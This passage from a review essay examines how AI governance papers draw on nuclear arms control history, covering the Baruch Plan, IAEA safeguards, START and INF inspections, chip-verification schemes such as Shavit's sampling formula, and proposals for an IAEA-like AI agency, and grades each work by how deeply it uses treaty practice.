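The third lesson concerns what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", the failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce in ordinary operation when small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Maas's sources for nuclear accidents include a declassified account of a near-disaster in 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. He argued that many military uses of AI would remain open to such accidents, so a promise of "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates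 on autonomous weapons, would be largely inadequate as a safeguard. This matters to treaty drafters because a state could honour such a clause in full and still have an accident.

Norms are the part of nuclear arms control that transfers least well to AI. A state that wanted a nuclear weapon had to obtain rare material and build large plants, which gave norms time to take hold. Software spreads more easily. Maas knew this, and pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology and hard to monitor.

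Maas's article has 58 citations in Scopus. Eoin McNamara argued similarly in 2024 that the process that established nuclear taboos could also stigmatise unethical uses of AI. But Maas was interested in why states accept restraint, and none of the titles in his long reference list concerns how inspections are conducted. On the four-grade scale, his article belongs at grade 2, with parts that reach grade 3.

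### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the most thorough of the early studies. It examines the years 1944 to 1951, when people in and around government seriously discussed placing atomic energy under international control. Waqar Zaidi had already published on earlier proposals for international control of aviation, and Allan Dafoe had written a research agenda for AI governance in 2018. They published the study through GovAI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and at the centre of the field.

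In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open negotiations, but he offered no mechanism. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, proposed one in November 1945. His plan started with sharing scientific information, moved to inspections with a gradual exchange of data on raw materials and plants, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses.

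The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 went much further, because its drafters thought inspections alone could not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mining, refining and production, and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, altered the plan before taking it to the United Nations in June 1946. His version would have returned mining and refining to private industry, abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters and imposed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" on violators.

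The Soviet Union answered within days with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The other members understood the abstentions as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure partly to the order of the steps. Baruch wanted Soviet resources surveyed at the outset, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then walked away, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan would make it show both at once. An AI agreement could raise the same problem if one government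 had to declare all its data centres before the other accepted any limit on training. Hatz reports that Geist and his RAND co-authors later drew a similar lesson, concluding that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

Their other main explanation is that inspection creates a security risk for the inspected side. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and Zaidi and Dafoe could not imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both governments. They took this theory from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which Fujimoto and Benz also cite. They concluded that better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as military parity or a Soviet Union content with junior status.

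The study also describes in detail how badly governments handled technical knowledge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It took less than four. Few people could challenge him, because he controlled the secret information on which any estimate depended. An American war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

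The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also relied heavily on "denaturing", the idea that adding another isotope to nuclear fuel would spoil it for bombs while leaving it fit for reactors. Scientists criticised this soon after the plan became public, and it did not work out. AI proposals can take the same kind of risk when they depend on an unproven method of telling permitted from forbidden computation.

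Zaidi and Dafoe's account also qualifies Maas's second lesson. Scientists did shape policy in 1946, when J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the Acheson-Lilienthal committee how atomic energy worked and largely drafted its report. But Truman then gave the negotiations to Baruch, whose associates knew little about the subject, and a spy scare turned public opinion towards military control. The scientists had no effective response to either. Expert communities can start arms control, but in this case politicians decided whether it continued.

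Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the episode is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so readers should learn more from how people behaved at each stage than from the final result. They had much thinner sources for the Soviet side. They also listed ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. For example, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more AI would stop being an advantage.

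They relied mostly on historians but also read memoranda and diplomatic papers from the negotiations, which is grade 4 work. The negotiations failed, so no inspectors went out under the plan and there are no inspection records to read.

The study has reached newcomers to the field through BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety and reproduces the study's lessons in *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Even so, in 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong thought the story unfamiliar enough to introduce it in a post titled *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and said they were unsure which of its lessons mattered most.

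### Ord on the Manhattan Project, and a survey of treaties

The philosopher Toby Ord studied the years before the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe thanked him for examining the period in 2021, a year before he published *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Ord (2022) treated the wartime race as close to a natural experiment, because all five major powers attempted a bomb. He also dated the end of Szilard's campaign for secrecy to 22 April 1939, when Joliot-Curie's team published its second key article. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

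Ord draws his main conclusion for AI from Soviet spying. Some people had suggested leaving much of the work on AI safety until a developer was close to building a very powerful system. According to Hatz's summary, Ord replied that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time left for safety.

Ord also reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. They could not have kept that control for long, because lower-grade ore is common. This precedent suggests that control of the chip supply may not limit AI indefinitely, although making advanced chips is much harder than finding low-grade uranium. Ord valued the bomb's history for its hints about dangers, calling it a "detailed account of another traveller's journey in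 a nearby land", and did not set out to study treaties.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied treaties in their 2022 CNAS report, the source of the broad definition of arms control. They asked why attempts to limit weapons have succeeded or failed, and included an appendix of cases from antiquity to modern times. They concluded that success depends on two factors, which a journal version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), explains in full.

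Arms control depends on desirability and feasibility. To judge desirability, governments weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting the political order. Feasibility depends partly on whether states can agree clearly on what they are restraining and can verify compliance. A ban can therefore fail because the weapon wins battles, however horrible it is, or because nobody can define what is banned, even if everyone wants the ban.

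According to CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, but that limits might work in specific cases. Because they thought software was hard to verify, they favoured restrictions on particular, well-defined capabilities that rivals would both want to limit. Of the early studies, theirs draws on the widest range of real agreements. It offers a general theory of when arms control works, but does not explain how to write an inspection protocol.

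### What a count of 43 proves

Hatz's review covers 43 works, all chosen because they use nuclear history. It shows that some AI governance scholarship engages with that history, but not how common such work is, because Hatz did not count the rest of the literature and did not claim to. The 43 works would be a tenth of the literature if it had 430 works in total, but only a hundredth if it had 4,300.

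Hatz's count is also incomplete. Her references omit McNamara's paper, *AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) and *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, 2020). *AI for Peace* answered a US government commission's call for ideas by going back to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, dealt with verification, technical controls and confidence-building measures for military AI. Hatz's exclusions may account for some of these gaps, but the true number of works is probably higher than 43.

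Hatz names six of the 43 works, about 14%, as examples of detailed historical analysis: those by Grace, Ord, Zaidi and Dafoe, Baker, Hickey, and Ding. The works by Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe cover years before there was any nuclear arms treaty for inspectors to check. Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspectors face a similar problem, but the one Ding describes did not arise from checking a treaty. Only two of the 43 works, or 5%, focus on how parties verified an agreement: Baker's on nuclear verification and Hickey's on the INF Treaty.

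These percentages are uncertain because Hatz offers the six works as examples and did not code every work for depth. Someone who did might well include more. Adding the four other works she cites for using the history of arms treaties, including Maas's and Scharre and Lamberth's, brings the total to ten, or 23%. She also did not record which authors had read inspection reports or talked to inspectors, so her data can't show how many works reach grade 4.

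The early studies refute the claim that AI governance writers never looked at arms control. Some of the field's central figures studied it, and Zaidi and Dafoe did so more carefully than many critics of the analogy acknowledge. But the deepest of this early work concerned the Baruch Plan, which failed before any inspections took place. Zaidi and Dafoe, who were among the people who knew this history best, ended their 2021 paper by recommending further study of the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

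Some of that work is now under way. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, produced at a research sprint organised by Hatz's centre, compares nuclear agreements since 1963 with those on other weapons to test whether nuclear agreements have a distinctive design that could transfer to AI. Baker had already studied nuclear verification in 2023, and Hickey the INF Treaty in 2024.

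## How papers on verifying AI computing use treaty practice

In April 2023 Baker, a writer in the AI field, made a complaint close to the weak form of the claim. Baker wrote that Maas, Scharre and Lamberth, and Zaidi and Dafoe had all used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, but that apparently nobody had looked closely at how the parties checked compliance. Baker set out to fill that gap, and several later papers on compute verification cite Baker's paper where they might have consulted the treaties directly.

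### Three kinds of nuclear agreement

Baker, then at Stanford, did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The report divides nuclear agreements into non-proliferation treaties, US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, Baker asked how the parties checked compliance and how often the checks failed.

Under non-proliferation treaties, the IAEA relies heavily on outside help to find undeclared sites. Baker counts four states in which it investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War. No nuclear treaty obliges intelligence agencies to share what they know. Anyone proposing an international agency to find secret data centres would have to explain how its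 inspectors would learn where to look.

The US-Soviet treaties became more intrusive in stages. The SALT agreements of 1972 relied on satellites and other remote methods because the Soviets rejected inspections for fear of spying. The INF Treaty brought on-site inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and START I extended them to long-range ones. Both treaties also used "perimeter portal continuous monitoring" at a few missile assembly plants. Some 30 foreign monitors lived beside a plant and, without ever entering it, checked large objects leaving through designated exits, using an X-ray scanner if necessary.

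States rely mostly on distant sensors to verify test bans. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it runs a global network, planned at about 300 stations, that detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air as well as radioactive particles. The treaty would also allow on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved.

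### How well the checks worked

Baker's main historical finding is that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures. Earlier, weaker systems failed. For example, standard IAEA safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

The good record of treaty verification rests on few hard tests, as Baker partly acknowledges. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while an Additional Protocol applied to it, and inspectors did find traces of undeclared activity there. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol had undeclared material. It seems that neither Washington nor Moscow ever tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a ratified treaty allowed, so nobody knows how quickly inspectors would have noticed.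 The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but North Korea also announced them.

The one serious case of suspected cheating under a treaty with extensive inspections involved the INF Treaty. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Development had begun about five years earlier. Baker tentatively calls the monitoring adequate because Russia had not finished testing the missile when it was accused. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union once had.

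By Baker's measure, detecting a violation counts as a success even if the treaty then collapses, as this one did. Russia's suspension of New START does not count as a failure either, because Russia announced it. Since Baker wrote, New START has expired and the IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Neither event overturns the finding, because nobody succeeded in hiding a violation from the inspectors. But the designers of an AI agreement need to worry as much about a partner that openly stops cooperating as about one that cheats.

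### What negotiators argued about

Baker's account of the negotiations draws on sources close to the talks, including a declassified three-volume history of how the standard safeguards agreement was negotiated, a similar review for the Additional Protocol, and a book by Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START.

These sources show governments defending specific interests. Japan wanted especially strict secrecy rules for IAEA inspectors. Major uranium and thorium producers opposed safeguards on mining. Non-nuclear states feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states volunteered to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants. START I let either side suspend nearly all of its inspections while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. New START kept an exchange of missile flight-test data because some senators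 thought it had been central to the earlier treaty's success, though by Gottemoeller's account New START's verification no longer needed it.

The offer to open civilian plants is the most useful of these examples for AI. Other states might ask a government with most of the world's advanced chips to make a similar offer before they let inspectors into their own data centres.

Baker also asks why the standard safeguards agreement left out secret facilities. Experts give several reasons. Negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would find such sites, that few states could build a whole fuel cycle alone, that far-reaching inspections were politically impossible, and that the IAEA had no good way to search. Baker warns that the experts typically offer little evidence. If these explanations are right, the belief about the fuel cycle is a warning for compute treaties, which also assume that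 a dangerous activity will stay too difficult for most actors.

The report reaches grade 4 because it uses negotiating records. Baker also received feedback from people who knew the system: John Carlson, who had written for Australia's safeguards office on detecting undeclared nuclear activity, and Warren Stern. According to a footnote, one expert reviewer disagreed about whether states' reluctance to pass new laws had been a significant obstacle. But Baker conducted no interviews and concedes that the available sources leave out many details of the negotiations. The report relies largely on a textbook and the treaty texts for inspection methods.

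### Baker's two preparations for an AI agreement

Baker applies this history to a treaty that sets rules for training AI on thousands of specialised chips, with checks based on mechanisms built into the chips. Baker expects resistance to come mainly from cost, fears of exposing secrets, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. The report calls a difficulty "manageable" if a nuclear agreement faced one at least as great and its verification system was still adopted and worked.

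The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so disclosing the location of a data centre looks tolerable by comparison. Under New START, the United States and Russia also let each other's inspectors stand close to covered warheads. The parallel holds only if inspectors can check a chip without seeing the data or code on it. Baker therefore calls for developing inspection methods that protect privacy, resist sabotage and don't cost too much.

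Baker made rough estimates of the cost of inspecting chips. If a violation needed 10,000 chips out of a world stock of 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding one of them. If it needed 100,000 chips, they would have to examine 58,000. Baker estimates that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year. Interruptions from chip inspections would cost about 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker also compares the 100 to 1,000 large data centres then thought to exist with the IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year, a figure that probably includes other kinds of visit.

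Baker notes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and extended to undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI whose legal powers and methods can expand quickly once governments are willing.

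This optimistic conclusion depends on the preparations, and it assumes that somebody will develop an inspection method that reveals nothing sensitive, which is the hardest technical problem in the field. Baker admits that nuclear treaties offer no obvious model for checking how software or computer hardware is used. States are also probably less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification, which they negotiated after clear demonstrations of the danger. Starting small is risky too, because later improvements can be slow to take effect. The IAEA could adopt some by majority vote, but those that needed ratification in each state took years longer, and many states still lack them.

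Baker sketches in an appendix how inspectors could account for advanced chips from factory to scrapping, and stresses that this is not a policy proposal. The sketch includes perimeter monitoring at chip factories, though Baker notes in a footnote that New START dropped such monitoring because it was expensive and not very useful.

### Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips

Baker relied on the technical work of Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, for the idea that chips could keep a usable record of their activity. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) aimed to let a developer or government prove that its chips had not taken part in a forbidden training run, without revealing its model or data. Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022.

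Under Shavit's scheme, special firmware on each chip saves a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at random moments. The data centre's owner keeps a transcript of every training run and must show that the run would have produced the saved fingerprint. Governments monitor the supply chain by maintaining a directory of chip owners. Inspectors choose chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for damage that suggests tampering.

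Slightly simplified, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is

s = (M / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − qw)

where s is the number of chips inspected in each monitoring period, M is the length of that period in days, T is the length of the training run in days, and p is the probability of detection that the inspectors want. The share of the owner's chips that the run occupies is q, and w is the chance that one of those chips has saved a fingerprint.

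Suppose an owner secretly uses 1% of its chips for a 30-day run, and each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching the run within a 30-day period must check 242 chips. That number is the same whether the owner has 100,000 chips or 10 million, because it depends on the share of chips used in the run. If the run used 1,000 chips out of 10 million, inspectors would have to check about 24,000.

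Shavit derived this formula from scratch. Baker reports that the IAEA has long used a similar method, sampling containers at random and aiming for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. For tamper-evident packaging, Shavit cites research on microprocessors, though IAEA inspectors had decades of experience with seals.

Shavit cites treaties mainly to show that a system for verifying AI computing is possible. He points to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to Russia's acceptance of random US missile inspections under the START treaties. He also estimates that about 232 inspectors, close to the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days. The estimate assumes that the world has 10 million chips and that each inspector checks 1,000 a year, a rate not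 based on any actual inspectorate. It also leaves out the staff who would verify the transcripts.

About five of Shavit's 70 references deal with how earlier agreements worked, and one of them is Baker's report, then unpublished. Shavit's history is sometimes imprecise. Shavit presents the 1970 treaty as a response to the problem that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and says that it empowered the IAEA to verify compliance, but the agency had already been applying safeguards on a smaller scale before the treaty.

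Shavit's paper belongs at grade 2, though this is not a criticism of its engineering. Shavit listed the unsolved problems, including how to tell AI training from other heavy computing and how to detect a forged transcript. He also urged companies to practise physical inspections of chips with governments and non-profits.

### Where chips stop resembling uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), is a broad survey of how governments might use compute to regulate AI. An appendix compares chips with uranium. Miners and processors turn ore into uranium concentrate, and enrichment turns that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor.

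The parallel isn't exact, because uranium is the material being processed, whereas a chip does the processing. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre like an enrichment plant. The counterpart of enriched uranium would then be the trained model, but Sastry and colleagues see a serious difference between the two. Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, and a person with moderate expertise could then use it without the huge computing resources that went into training it. A bomb design is not closely comparable, since it does not supply the material needed to build the bomb. Even perfect chip accounting could therefore fail to contain a model whose weights had leaked.

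Chips also emit no radiation, so customs officers would find them harder to detect than nuclear material. Many nuclear inspections depend on matching radioactive emissions to the composition of uranium or plutonium. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a single company performs some steps in their production, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

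The comparison draws almost entirely on non-proliferation, where suppliers restrict what others can obtain. It offers much less on how two rivals that already have the technology might limit each other. Hatz reports the criticism that, under proposals built on this model, a club of advanced states may widen the gap between countries, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

Sastry and colleagues mention only one precedent from US-Soviet practice, in a single sentence near the end of their paper. They suggest pilot studies for compute governance like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which they credit with showing that seismographs could detect nuclear tests. One of the two sources they cite compares seismic measurements of an explosion's yield with another method. Yield was the sensitive issue, because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped it and President Reagan had accused the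 Soviet Union of exceeding the cap. The two countries ratified the treaty only after the experiment. The paper should have discussed the experiment in more detail, because a joint trial that helps settle a dispute over measurement is a more useful model for AI than a demonstration that detection works.

The paper's acknowledgements list Maas, Scharre, Dafoe and Baker as readers, all of whom had written on arms control. But the appendix calls the IAEA the "International Atomic Energy Administration", an error that someone who had worked there would probably have caught. The comparison is grade 2 because it draws careful general lessons, mostly from secondary works.

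### The INF Treaty and the problem of telling uses apart

In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, asks how one state can tell whether another's AI models serve civilian or military purposes. The paper takes its central idea from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that a technology is hardest to monitor when its military and civilian uses look alike and both sectors depend on it.

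Hickey rates each part of an AI system by how easily outsiders can tell its uses apart. Algorithms score "very low", data "low", compute between low and medium, and military hardware "high". Aegis, a US missile defence system, is an example of such hardware. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported placing it in the Black Sea in 2009 because it could do little against Russian missiles. Deploying a general-purpose model could not signal a limited purpose in this way, since its owner could easily switch it to other tasks.

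Hickey uses the INF Treaty as a case study for four ways to reduce this confusion: red lines for military competition, more information sharing, the use of AI models to make states' activities more transparent, and limits on particular weapon platforms. The last is closest to what the treaty did, which was to ban ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors did not have to judge what a government intended to do with a missile, but they still needed neutron readings to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25, the example that Fujimoto and Benz use. A rule about an AI model's purpose would be far harder to check than a rule about a missile's range.

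Hickey's paper deals less with inspection than its place beside Baker's in Hatz's review might suggest. Most of it develops the theory of distinguishability, and it cites Baker on tracking compute through inspections and satellites. Hickey also says that nuclear technology has clear dividing lines between weapons and power, the contrast that Röhrlich objects to. But by Baker's account, operators can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material. The paper earns grade 2, or 3 if the treaty case study counts as the study of a mechanism.

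### Six layers of verification

After 2024 the work became more technical. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check the use of thousands of AI chips over several months:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that record signs such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
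- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If fully implemented, each of the six verification methods could verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. But according to the report, many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. Only the last three methods, which depend on people, could offer some assurance with little preparation.

The report draws on nuclear practice in giving verifiers two tasks. They must confirm that declared computing follows the rules and that nobody is hiding undeclared computing. IAEA safeguards came to work this way after 1991. Interviews and intelligence also have nuclear precedents. Baker's earlier report describes the Additional Protocol's wide authority to interview people in a state's nuclear programme and shows how often intelligence prompted an investigation.

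Baker and colleagues give less practical detail on some points than the 2023 report. They suggest that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The 2023 report also noted that the IAEA does not report every anomaly or refusal to the Security Council, and seems to save that step for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same pressure to tolerate small refusals.

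The report draws on 18 interviews with experts. It would reach grade 4 if some of those interviewed had negotiated or inspected under a treaty. We can't tell from the number of interviews, because experts on chips and computer security would be just as relevant to most of the report. Its written sources on treaties include a textbook on safeguards and an interview with Roland Timerbaev, a diplomat who helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker (2023) also cites both.

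### The papers of 2026

More recent papers build on this work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements. It cites Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, and uses data on known data centres and research on locating chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which also cites the 2025 report, extends the subject from training runs to limits on research itself. It warns that work on verification could guide evaders. The IAEA has dealt with this problem for years and, as Shavit noted, keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret.

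*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres, chip factories and storage sites "currently deployable". It describes the IAEA as a frequent reference point and lists the parts of its system: material accounting, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Its evidence that inspections are feasible comes from AI researchers. Barnett and colleagues found no technological hurdles to regular data-centre inspections, and a 2024 study of verification methods by Wasil and colleagues concluded that physical inspections need some more research but no fundamental breakthrough. However, Brundage and colleagues thought the most demanding audits, which would include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

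These are mostly judgements about technology. The unused challenge inspections for chemical weapons suggest that an inspection is deployable in practice only if some government will ask for it and another will admit the inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance* also lists the inability to provide continuous monitoring as a weakness of physical inspections. The IAEA uses seals and cameras for that purpose, as Baker had described in 2023.

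### The papers graded

The grades concern each paper's use of treaty experience, not its technical work.

| Paper | Treaties used | Mechanism borrowed | Kind of source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT I, INF, START I, New START, test bans | Declarations, random sampling, seals, cameras, perimeter monitoring, challenge inspections | Treaty texts, negotiating histories, a negotiator's book, IAEA reports, a textbook | 4 |
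| Shavit, 2023 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, START | Random inspections | Mostly secondary works, including Baker | 2 |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, test-ban experiment of 1988 | Tracking from factory to user, joint trials | Mostly secondary works, a White House statement | 2 |
| Hickey, 2024 | INF | Limits on weapon types that outsiders can recognise | Political science, Baker | 2 or 3 |
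| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Separate checks on declared and undeclared activity, staff interviews | A textbook, a negotiator's recollections, 18 expert interviews | 3, or 4 if the experts included treaty practitioners |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026 | IAEA safeguards | On-site inspection | Feasibility ratings by AI researchers | 1, for its discussion of inspections |

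Only one paper certainly reaches grade 4, and the other candidate has the same lead author. A defender of the field could call this a sensible division of labour, because someone designing chip firmware does not need to read the negotiating history of the safeguards agreement if a colleague has summarised it clearly. The writers were also in close contact. Baker and Shavit thank each other, and Sastry and colleagues thank both.

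But when one report supplies most of the history, its omissions spread to the papers that rely on it, and readers tend to miss the qualifications its author put in footnotes. Hickey cites Baker on satellites and inspections but repeats the mistaken contrast between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which Baker's background section contradicts.

### What the papers borrow and what they leave out

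Most of the borrowed mechanisms concern objects that inspectors can count. Owners declare their chips, each chip has an identifier, inspectors check a random sample, and tamper-evident packaging shows whether anyone has interfered. To detect hidden facilities, the papers add satellites, intelligence and inspections on demand. Nearly all of these mechanisms come from IAEA safeguards, with some from START and New START.

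Chemical weapons inspections are the most obvious gap. Baker covers only nuclear agreements, and mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention in footnotes as one of two other major arms agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements. The treaty precedents in Shavit's paper and in the appendix by Sastry and colleagues are also nuclear. Yet OPCW inspectors have visited commercial plants for more than 25 years, and the owners of those plants want to protect trade secrets. A cloud company has more in common with a chemical manufacturer than with a missile base. The biological weapons treaty offers a different lesson, since in 2001 governments gave up a long effort to agree on inspections for it.

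The other major treaty Baker names in that footnote is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across many countries. It could offer lessons for AI because its parties had to count large numbers of mass-produced items.

The papers also barely cover how parties settled disagreements once a treaty was in force. Under New START, the two governments raised questions about implementation in a body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Baker's report mentions it only by its initials, in a quotation from the US State Department. An AI agreement would need such a forum at least as much, because its technical limits would go out of date faster. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review compute rules at least once a year, but the model they offer is a US domestic programme for dangerous pathogens, which the government can revise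 without a rival's agreement.

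## Proposals for an international AI agency and the dispute over the nuclear model

Papers on compute verification explain how inspectors might check AI chips, but most leave open who would employ the inspectors. Other writers started with the institution and most often modeled it on the IAEA. Anyone who proposes copying an agency should know how it works, so these proposals are a fair test of the weak form of the claim.

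### From OpenAI's statement to a literature

In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The agency would have the power to inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. The proposal is a grade 1 use of treaty history because it names an existing agency and lists the powers an AI counterpart should have.

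Nindler's 2019 article on the United Nations and existential risk proposed an agency to enforce a treaty on safe AI research, with the IAEA and the test-ban organisation as precedents. In extreme cases, the Security Council could back the agency with force. In 2021 the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Like the IAEA, it would have a board of governors to supervise its work between annual conferences of all members.

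Both proposals appear in *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI. They collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, such as bodies that build scientific consensus, run joint research or enforce restrictions. The IAEA was the most prominent example in discussions of enforcement. Maas and Villalobos concluded that "most of the time proposals are vague" and leave out the design details that an institution's success would depend on.

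That verdict strongly supports the weak form of the claim, because it comes from inside the field and rests on dozens of proposals. But it is a slightly different complaint, since a proposal can be vague about voting rules and budgets even if its author knows a good deal about safeguards.

Maas and Villalobos also relay a criticism by Sepasspour and Law about speed. The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, but it took a leading role in non-proliferation only with the treaty of 1968 and gained stronger inspection powers in 1997. AI developers would be unlikely to wait forty years for an agency to mature. The review is grade 2 because it draws general lessons like this one from many institutions without examining any of them closely.

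Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, asked what international bodies could usefully do. Ho works at Google DeepMind, and the co-authors include Dafoe, Robert Trager of Oxford and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. They describe four possible institutions:

- an expert commission on the risks and opportunities of AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
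- a governance organisation that would set safety standards and might monitor compliance;
- a partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI;
- a joint safety research project, similar to the physics laboratory CERN.

Ho and colleagues draw on the IAEA in two of their four institutional models. They note that some observers want an international body to detect and inspect large data centres, which would be "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards". They also mention the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel, as a precedent for an organisation that holds a powerful technology and controls access to it.

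They give more thought to how aviation rules spread. Many states refuse entry to flights from countries that do not meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly restrict AI imports from countries not certified by the new organisation. A state might then join to protect its exports even if it did not worry much about AI. This is one possible answer to Panda's question about what countries would get in return for accepting inspectors.

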